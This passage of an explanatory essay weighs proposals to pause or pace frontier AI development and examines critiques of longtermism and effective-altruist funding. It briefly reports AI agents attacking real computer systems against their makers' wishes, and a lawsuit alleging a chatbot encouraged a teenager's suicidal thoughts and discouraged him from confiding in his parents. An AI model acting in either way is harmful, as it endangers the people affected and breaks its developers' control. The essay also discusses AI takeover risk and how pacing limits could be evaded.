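None of these proposals has to appeal to future generations, although Bostrom developed his principle with the long-run future in mind. Yudkowsky and Soares think that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone now alive will almost certainly die. If they are right, living people have nothing to gain from building it. Amodei writes about cures for disease and about near-term damage, such as AI agents taking over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. Lifland and colleagues aim to minimise existential risk, which includes the risk that everyone alive today will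 be killed.

Counting future generations makes more difference to the decision when the risk is modest and the delay is long. At a 10 per cent risk, people alive today have no reason to wait more than about 13 years, but a longtermist could reasonably wait much longer.

### How much time did Anthropic gain?

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He said the delay would last at least six weeks, that the company wanted to improve its security and the model's alignment, and that no incident had prompted it. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that advance its models to projects including alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

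Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using that model for research on making future models more capable (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei, its CEO, wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first. The aim is to stop AI from improving AI faster than people can follow.

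Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so its next model should start training late but with better methods. The estimate comes from the AI Futures Project's model of how AI speeds up AI research, and Lifland thinks it is slightly too low. Six weeks is still a long time in the race between American companies, which Amodei says are rarely more than a few months apart.

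In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use the same project's model to estimate how much waiting periods would delay superintelligence. They estimate that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The total delay is longer than a single wait because the rule applies to each new AI model, but it is limited because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

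A stricter option is to limit how much computing power companies may use to make AI more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. The table shows the reduction in AI risk needed to justify each delay, assuming a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year. If only people alive today count, the required reductions are about 7.5 times as large.

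| Measure | Estimated delay | Reduction in AI risk needed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | 2–3 days | 0.0007 percentage points |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 37 days | 0.01 points |
| 60-day wait for every new model | 126 days | 0.03 points |
| 15 per cent cap on capabilities research | About a year | 0.1 points |
| Ten-year treaty, for illustration | 10 years | 1 point |

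So the problem with the milder measures is that they gain little time, not that their downsides are too large. Gould and Bostock find that none of the steps Amodei has proposed in detail would provide the extra year or two he hopes for. Larsen and Dean doubt that even a year would be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use that year to negotiate something more lasting.

The cap may cause only a year's delay because computing power keeps growing. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company devotes 64 per cent of its computing to capabilities research. In the AI Futures model, computing power grows about 2.8-fold a year. At that rate, 15 per cent of the company's computers would do as much work after 17 months as 64 per cent do today. A regulator who wanted a longer delay would have to keep lowering the cap.

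Counting days also leaves out how people use them. In the same example, the company initially devotes 16 times as much computing to capabilities as to other research, such as safety, but less than twice as much after a reallocation. This differential technological development within a single company could reduce the risk considerably even if superintelligence arrived only slightly later. For the same reason, moving 100 people to projects such as alignment may be more valuable than Anthropic's two or three days.

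The forecasts are shaky. *AI Takeoff* (Ronbodkin, 2026) adapts the AI Futures model so that AI improves more slowly at judging which experimental results will matter in the real world. That change alone moves the forecast arrival of AI that outperforms top experts from June 2027 to February 2029. Estimates of a delay may be more reliable than estimates of a date, because a delay is the difference between two forecasts and an error common to both partly cancels out. Even so, "two to three days" is a rough estimate.

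Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a company has slowed down. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and moved on to the next stage of the same models, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that somebody would probably blow the whistle on a fake pause. Larsen and Dean's proposal would make a slowdown easier to check, because companies would log how they use their computers and independent auditors would verify the totals.

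OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested a different limit, based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Developers would agree not to train models below a certain perplexity until people could understand and monitor AI better. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think this would help but that companies could cheat. For example, a model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable and still predict ordinary text badly.

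### How could a pause misfire?

Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. In many of them, development moves elsewhere. If only some companies or countries stop, the rest may carry on with less care. An exemption for national security could push the work into the military, where there is less public oversight. Parties to a treaty might also cheat.

Lifland and colleagues answer that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and worse methods to steal. Suppose the United States leads by nine months and stops for twelve. If China keeps up its usual speed, it ends up three months ahead. If it moves at only half that speed without new American models to copy, the United States still leads by three months. This argument could justify a pause of about a year, but Lifland thinks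 many years are necessary, and a pause that long would need China's agreement. Bostrom suggests that two closely matched countries might at least suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centres are idle.

Computing power could also accumulate during a pause. At 2.8-fold growth a year, companies would have about eight times as much after two years, and AI might then improve suddenly before society had adapted to weaker systems. Yudkowsky and Soares would prevent this by also banning the infrastructure and algorithm research. Larsen and Dean would let companies use their chips to serve customers, and a regulator could then relax the cap gradually. This would avoid a sudden restart if everyone obeyed, but a company or government that broke the rules could immediately switch all those chips to research.

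Enforcing a slowdown might become oppressive, and Bostrom worries that a strong system of control could push the world towards totalitarianism. For now, auditors could watch a small number of companies and data centres, and Amodei compares his embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. This answers the worry well for a short pause. Over decades, however, better algorithms and chips could let people run dangerous models on consumer hardware, and enforcement would then have to reach into homes. Advocates of slowing down can fairly reply that racing ahead could also produce a tyranny, as MacAskill fears.

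For a longtermist, the most serious danger is that a temporary pause never ends. Bostrom compares this to standing at the edge of cold water, intending to swim but always putting it off for another minute. The people in charge might likewise decide "not today" every time the launch date came round. If we ignore background risk and treat a permanent ban as being as bad as extinction, a pause is worthwhile only if:

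fall in AI risk > (1 − AI risk) × chance it never ends ÷ (1 − chance it never ends)

Suppose AI carries a 10 per cent risk of existential catastrophe. If a pause has a 1 per cent chance of never ending, it must reduce that risk by about 0.9 percentage points to break even. At a 5 per cent chance, it must reduce the risk by 4.7 points, and at 10 per cent it must eliminate the risk. A permanent pause is less of a worry for those who care mainly about people alive today, because it would deprive those people of new medicine but wouldn't kill them all at once.

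The usual way to guard against an endless pause is to include a way to end it. The 2023 letter had a minimum term of six months, and the AI Futures Project would resume development if negotiations with China failed. Bostrom thinks competition among several developers would probably prevent endless postponement. He therefore finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to use up its own lead, since that kind of pause ends when a rival catches up. Anthropic's delay comes close to this. A global ban is much more at risk of becoming permanent. Under the 2025 statement's conditions, governments could argue indefinitely about whether scientists had reached a consensus. A firm end date would solve that problem, but companies could then launch AI even if it was still dangerous.

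Campaigners could also damage their own cause. If a pause comes too early, or people predict a disaster that doesn't happen, the public may ignore later warnings. Governments might impose useless paperwork, and companies might unite against safety researchers. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, thinks waiting is the greater danger. He suggests that superintelligence could arrive by early 2028, and that avoiding catastrophe in many scenarios therefore requires a pause or aggressive pacing within 6 to 12 months. If Ronbodkin's later date is more accurate, there is more time to prepare, and a pause in early 2027 could be premature. Bostrom adds that even a failed campaign might do some good, for instance by making governments more willing to fund safety research as an alternative.

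### Facts and values

Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree mostly about facts. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and that the right choices could make it very small. Lifland thinks many years are necessary, which is far longer than the American lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that careful work can make the danger small. The complaint seems fair, but nobody has shown that alignment will take a decade either. Other factual questions are whether China would keep an agreement, how much its companies rely on American models, and whether a government would end a ban, though people may not learn the answers until they try.

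Even if everyone accepted the same forecasts, people would still disagree about how much liberty to give up for safety, whether losing a vast future is as bad as killing everyone alive, and how much danger anyone may impose on the public for the sake of progress. Lifland and colleagues give the example of a rule requiring companies to keep existential risk below 1 per cent a month. Over a year, that could add up to an 11 per cent chance of catastrophe, more than a hundred times Carlsmith's figure for background risk. Someone dying of an incurable disease might accept that risk in return for a cure, but a longtermist has no comparable reason to hurry.

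## Does concern for the far future neglect people harmed by AI now?

Arguments about whether to delay superintelligence by two years or ten can seem remote to people whom today's AI has already hurt. In April 2025 Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in them. OpenAI denies that it caused his death. The same month, Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford published *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which used American payroll records to show that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13 per cent since late 2022 in the jobs most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed jobs. There was no such fall among more experienced workers in the same jobs. We would expect this pattern if AI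 were replacing beginners, but payroll records can't prove that it is.

Critics make four separate charges about how longtermism treats people living now:

- It ranks their suffering too low in principle.
- It draws attention and money away from them.
- It excuses harm done to them on the way to a great future.
- It lets a small, unrepresentative group decide for everyone.

Most of these charges appear in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023), a reply to the March 2023 letter that called for a six-month pause. The statement's four writers had worked together on "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. They called longtermism "a dangerous ideology" that ignores the harm AI systems already do, and complained that the letter did not mention exploited workers, stolen data, the flood of synthetic media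 or the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and to take responsibility for their products' output. They agreed with some of the letter, including its call for watermarks to help people recognise synthetic media.

Gebru and colleagues dismissed the "powerful digital minds" in the letter as imaginary, but later events count against that part of their reply. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* mentions that OpenAI's agents have since attacked real computer systems, including those of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The victims were people and companies that exist now, so AI that acts against its makers' wishes is no longer only a future danger.

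### Do living people come last?

For a strong longtermist, malaria matters mainly for what it does to later centuries. In his 2013 doctoral thesis, Beckstead used this kind of reasoning to conclude that saving a life in a rich country might be substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because rich countries innovate more and their workers are more productive. In practice, lives in poor countries cost far less to save, but most people would reject the ranking even if the costs were the same.

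Ozy Brennan defends longtermists in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* by pointing out that anyone who wants to limit climate change already accepts sacrifices today for people not yet born. Brennan adds that a healthy, educated and peaceful world would handle new dangers better, so helping people now usually helps later generations too. Large funders also spread their money across causes, funding the easiest gains in each instead of trying to exhaust the opportunities in one.

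The climate comparison shows that caring for future people isn't cruel, but it doesn't show how much living people should give up for them. The orchard argument works only if the best opportunities soon run out. In Greaves and MacAskill's table, AI work is 4,000 times as effective as bed nets even if humanity stays on Earth, so a strong longtermist would keep funding AI work for a very long time. Funders who still buy nets give living people more weight than strong longtermism does.

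Brennan also argues that the dispute about AI is really over facts, because anyone who expects AI to kill everyone within 30 years will worry about it whatever their philosophy. Whether that is right depends on how large the risk is. Suppose a donor has $1 billion and counts only people alive today. At GiveWell's $5,500 per life, nets would save about 180,000 of them. AI safety work would have to cut the chance of human extinction by about 0.002 percentage points to do as well. If $1 billion prevents 1 per cent of AI catastrophes, as Greaves and MacAskill suppose, the results are:

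| Chance that AI kills everyone | Living people saved by AI safety work, in expectation | Living people saved by nets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 82,000 | 180,000 |
| 0.22% | 180,000 | 180,000 |
| 1% | 820,000 | 180,000 |
| 10% | 8.2 million | 180,000 |

Someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent can therefore choose AI safety without giving any weight to future generations. At 0.1 per cent, the minimum that Greaves and MacAskill assume, nets do more good for living people, and a donor who funds AI safety instead lets some of them die for the sake of future generations. If the 1 per cent figure is ten times too high, the two options do equal good for living people at a risk of 2.2 per cent.

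The philosopher Alice Crary rejects this way of comparing causes. In her 2021 essay *Against 'Effective Altruism'*, she argues that effective altruists try to judge the world from no particular point of view, and so miss what people can understand only from within a situation. She also thinks their methods favour interventions with measurable results over political movements that attack the causes of suffering. In a 2023 essay she extended the criticism to longtermism, which she thinks distracts from the political and economic roots of today's crises.

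Crary's complaint about measurement fits charity evaluators like GiveWell better than it fits work on AI, where nobody can measure the results. Effective altruists have also funded political movements. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes the organization as the earliest major funder of the American campaign to build more housing. But Crary's point about perspective still holds, because a donor can use a cost-effectiveness estimate to judge how many deaths $1 billion might prevent, but not whether the people who label disturbing material for AI companies have a right to better treatment.

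### Do warnings about extinction distract people?

If people can worry about only so much at once, stories about AI killing everyone might make them care less about biased software or lost jobs. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits. They then said how much various risks concerned them.

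Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. People were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe to begin with. A single experiment with about a thousand people in each group can usually detect a shift of an eighth of a standard deviation, which is roughly an eighth of a point on a typical five-point scale. So Hoes and Gilardi might have missed a very small distraction effect, but probably not a large one.

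The experiments had people read a few headlines, which is different from living through years of news coverage. They also measured what the public thinks, whereas many critics are more concerned about politicians, journalists and donors. A person can take on a new worry without giving up an old one, but a legislature that spends a week on extinction risk has less time to deal with chatbots. Hoes cautiously told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present problems.

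Work on political messages suggests that talking about present harms may be the better way to interest people in AI. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns centred on extinction have not produced lasting public engagement, because people find their own deaths hard to think about, underestimate exponential growth and can't see where they fit into the story. Concern rises more when the message is about work, relationships or mental health. People who fear extinction therefore have a practical reason to talk about cases like Adam Raine's. They risk treating the victims as a recruiting tool, but they have no obvious interest in keeping such cases quiet.

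### Who gets the money?

Effective altruists do have to choose between causes when they spend money. Until recently, AI received a fairly small share. According to the Longterm Wiki, AI safety accounted for about 12 per cent of the $2.8 billion that Coefficient Giving donated from 2017 to 2024. Coefficient Giving's published figures show that its spending on AI has grown very quickly since then. The table compares them with those in GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026).

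| Grants | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety, from Coefficient Giving | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |
| Biosecurity, from Coefficient Giving | $65 million | Over $150 million so far |
| Global health and poverty, through GiveWell | $418 million | Around $1 billion expected |

GiveWell's totals include money from Coefficient Giving and other donors. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* estimates that, across effective-giving organisations, about half of the money goes to global health and about 30 per cent to global catastrophic risks.

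Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) uses a public database of grants to count roughly $840 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025, including nearly $490 million for long-term and existential risk and only about $150 million for global health and development. Coefficient Giving says it directed over $1 billion that year, so the database probably leaves some grants out. Coefficient Giving's *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) gives a total of over $400 million for people and farm animals, which doesn't contradict Jacobin's figure for global health because it includes animals.

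These figures are for 2025, before the one-off surge that raised funding for GiveWell's recommendations to $1 billion. That is more than six times what Jacobin counted for global health, but Jacobin's criticism could easily become accurate again once the surge ends.

Belief in powerful AI is one reason for the increase. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) explains that AI could make the world much richer if people handle it safely, which would leave less need for global health donations later. A funder who expects this should spend its health budget sooner. But Coefficient Giving is giving more mainly because it expects much more money from its largest donors and others, though the amount depends on the value of some very volatile assets. Its chief executive expects the AI boom to produce a surge of new philanthropy. Funding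 for malaria nets may therefore come to depend partly on the success of AI companies that many effective altruists think are endangering everyone.

The causes still compete for funding, and the chief executive acknowledges "some zero-sum budget decisions" between them in the letter. Eric Dalva, writing on a forum for effective altruists, called the GiveWell increase a bad decision because he expects much higher returns from AI, biosecurity and several other causes.

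Jacobin also argues that AI safety fails effective altruism's own tests of tractability and neglectedness, because nobody has a robust technical plan for safe AI and Anthropic is worth $1.5 trillion. The point about neglectedness confuses money for building AI with money for making it safe. But safety research is becoming less neglected too. 80,000 Hours' formula measures neglectedness by the percentage an extra dollar adds to spending. An extra $1 million would have added 0.6 per cent to Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants in 2024, when they came to $168 million, but would add only 0.1 per cent now. So unless the work has become six times as valuable in other respects, an extra dollar does less good than it did then. Coefficient Giving thinks better models have made safety research more tractable, which would offset some of the decline.

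Hardly any of this money will reach people like Raine's parents or an unemployed graduate. Coefficient Giving has invited proposals on how AI will affect health and well-being, especially in poorer countries, but Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) puts the budget at $10–30 million. That is at most 3 per cent of what Coefficient Giving expects to spend on AI safety this year. Other donors pay for some of the work that critics want. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists $500,000 for a group that holds technology companies to account and $3 million for a programme that will ask people in libraries across the United States how they want AI used.

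Longtermist funders neglect present harms from AI, at least compared with future ones. There is much less evidence that they diverted money from work on present harms. If Coefficient Giving had not funded work on future risks from AI, it would probably have spent more on vaccines, malaria nets and chicken welfare, not on helping workers who lose their jobs to AI.

### The TESCREAL critique

Timnit Gebru, one of the authors of the 2023 reply, later developed a broader attack with Émile Torres, a philosopher who used to be a longtermist. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres (2024) argue that a group of related ideologies motivates much of the effort to build AGI. The name comes from their initials. In Brennan's summary, they are:

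- **Transhumanism**, which favours using technology to enhance humans, for example by greatly extending their lives.
- **Extropianism**, which favours settling space and creating or becoming many kinds of posthuman minds.
- **Singularitarianism**, the belief that humans will create a superhuman intelligence fairly soon.
- **Cosmism**, which is nearly the same as extropianism.
- **Rationalism**, the community that Yudkowsky founded to help people reason better.
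- **Effective altruism** and **longtermism**.

Gebru and Torres trace these ideas to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. One link is the biologist Julian Huxley, a leading member of the British Eugenics Society who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957. They argue that eugenicists' racism, ableism and other prejudices remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. In their view, this leads companies to make systems that harm marginalised people and centralise power, while talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps those companies avoid responsibility. They want researchers to build testable systems for defined tasks instead of a machine that is supposed to do everything.

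The history is real but selective, since effective altruism also descends from Singer's argument about refugees in Bengal, which has nothing to do with eugenics. An idea can also have shameful origins without sharing their faults. Eugenicists sterilised people by force, whereas most transhumanists want individuals to choose their own enhancements. Still, Gebru and Torres have some grounds for the connection. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* discusses selecting embryos for intelligence, and Yudkowsky and Soares hope that genetically engineered geniuses could help humanity survive. People who value intelligence so highly should expect to be asked how they regard less intelligent people.

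Whether these ideologies drive the pursuit of AGI depends on who is pursuing it. Torres (2026), in *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL*, cites a New York Times profile of Dario Amodei. In 2007 he was telling a friend about *The Singularity Is Near*, by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, and saying that superhuman AI might arrive in their lifetimes. This is good evidence that singularitarian ideas influenced Amodei long before he had a company to promote. It is weak evidence about the motives of Amazon or Oracle, for which profit is reason enough.

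Brennan's main objection is that the label groups opponents together. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that people who delay AI are responsible for the deaths of sick children. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections. Yudkowsky and Andreessen share some assumptions, including that AI will greatly influence the future and that our descendants should spread through space. But an effective altruist can worry about AI without accepting any transhumanist beliefs.

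The label seems useful for showing outsiders what people in Silicon Valley take for granted, but not for predicting whether someone wants AI sooner or later. Globaia, which published a guide to the paper, notes that not everyone associated with the seven ideologies accepts all of them, and that many people who work on AI don't know how close their own views are to these ideologies.

### Does a great future excuse harm on the way?

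Torres's most serious worry is that people who believe they are protecting a paradise will think almost anything is permissible. Brennan answers that the evidence is mostly thought experiments. Philosophers in general discuss repugnant cases, and longtermists usually treat an argument for killing people to reduce extinction risk by a tiny amount as a paradox to solve, not as advice. Rationalists and effective altruists call refusing to follow an argument that far "getting off the crazy train", though Brennan admits that they find it hard to say why they stop at one point and not another.

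Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, recounts that MacAskill persuaded Sam Bankman-Fried, who later committed fraud at FTX, to "earn to give", which means taking a highly paid job in order to donate the money. Torres also objects to the $18.5 million that an effective altruist organisation spent on a grand house near Oxford.

Brennan replies that effective altruists universally condemned the fraud, and that 80,000 Hours has consistently advised against harmful jobs. These are fair answers to the claim that the movement recommends crime, but they are less reassuring about self-deception. Stock (2026), in *Effective Altruism’s big payday*, observes that utilitarians can often convince themselves that whatever benefits them is also good for everyone. Scharpf (2026), in *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering*, adds that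 promises to give away billions, such as those of Anthropic's founders, don't excuse greed in making that money.

However, the people who build AI despite fearing it mostly argue, as Carlsmith does, that somebody else would build it anyway, rather than appealing to paradise. MacAskill used the same kind of reasoning in the paper on careers that Torres criticises, where he considered whether someone may work for an "immoral" organisation if another person would otherwise take the job. This excuse doesn't depend on the far future, and even an arms dealer can use it. So the charge has some force against effective altruists in the AI industry, but it is misdirected at longtermism.

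Brennan also directs the charge at Torres, who has called for slowing or completely halting technological innovation and, elsewhere, for an end to economic growth. Taken literally, these proposals would lead to many deaths, since premature babies and disabled people depend on technology and poor countries need growth to escape poverty. Brennan allows that Torres may have overstated the point, but people who want to protect the present from speculative futures can also ask for enormous sacrifices.

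### Who decides?

Gebru and colleagues wanted a say for the people AI affects most, such as immigrants under automated surveillance, artists whose work companies have taken, and workers traumatised by filtering what models produce. They argued that neither technology executives nor academics who depend on Silicon Valley for money should decide for these people.

Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from one couple, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. To move faster, it now requires only one person besides the main investigator to approve a typical grant on global catastrophic risks. Twelve days after a first conversation, it approved $10 million for an institute that will encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety. Jacobin complains that much of the AI money circulates within a small community of researchers and activists. Some of the connections are close. Coefficient Giving's chief executive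 discloses in his letter that his wife works for MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that Coefficient Giving has funded since 2019.

Speed makes sense if superintelligence may be only a few years away, and a funder that consulted the public on every grant would get little done. Other foundations also answer mainly to their own boards, but these funders' priorities differ more from other people's. Most Americans see at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. But Hoes and Gilardi's participants were much more worried about immediate harms, while Coefficient Giving spends more of its AI budget on existential risks.

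Following public opinion wouldn't necessarily be fairer, since voters in rich countries rarely put children in the Congo first either. The stronger complaint is about power over the public, because a company that builds superintelligence imposes a risk on everybody, while a donor who buys bed nets imposes almost none. Many longtermists agree, which is why they want governments to regulate AI companies.

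### What would help both groups?

Every side of the argument about pace can claim to speak for people living now. Andreessen argues for speed by pointing to sick children, while supporters of restraint can point to Raine and the young workers in Brynjolfsson's study. But money and health workers could prevent most deaths of young children in poorer countries without any new AI. GiveWell reports that over four million of these children die each year, and calculates that 87.5 per cent of such deaths would not happen at the death rates of rich countries. The case for speed is stronger for cancer and old age, which nobody yet knows how to cure.

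Several policies would help both people harmed by AI now and those who fear catastrophe. The Raines allege in their lawsuit that OpenAI cut its safety tests short to launch a model before Google could launch a rival. Longtermists worry about that kind of pressure too, and independent testing before release could catch both a chatbot that encourages suicide and an agent that breaks into other computers. If companies had to pay for the harm their systems cause, they would have a reason to slow down in both cases. In 2023, both the pause letter and its critics supported watermarks.

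Other measures would help one group at the expense of the other. A ban on training stronger models would leave in place the existing ones, which teenagers now talk to and which already do entry-level work. Pacing could even make matters worse for entry-level workers. If the government required AI companies to use at least 70 per cent of their computing power to serve customers, as Lifland and colleagues suggest, the companies would have more AI labour to sell and a strong reason to sell it cheaply. Disclosure is another source of conflict, because Gebru and colleagues want companies to publish their model designs so that outsiders can hold them to account, whereas many longtermists want to keep advanced methods secret from reckless rivals.

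The two camps might also disagree about how a pause should end. Gebru and Torres want researchers to give up on AGI altogether, and Brennan notes that Torres supports a possibly permanent moratorium on AI research. Most longtermists would regard a permanent ban as a disaster, so they could join Torres in campaigning to stop AI development in 2027 but oppose Torres over restarting it in 2047.
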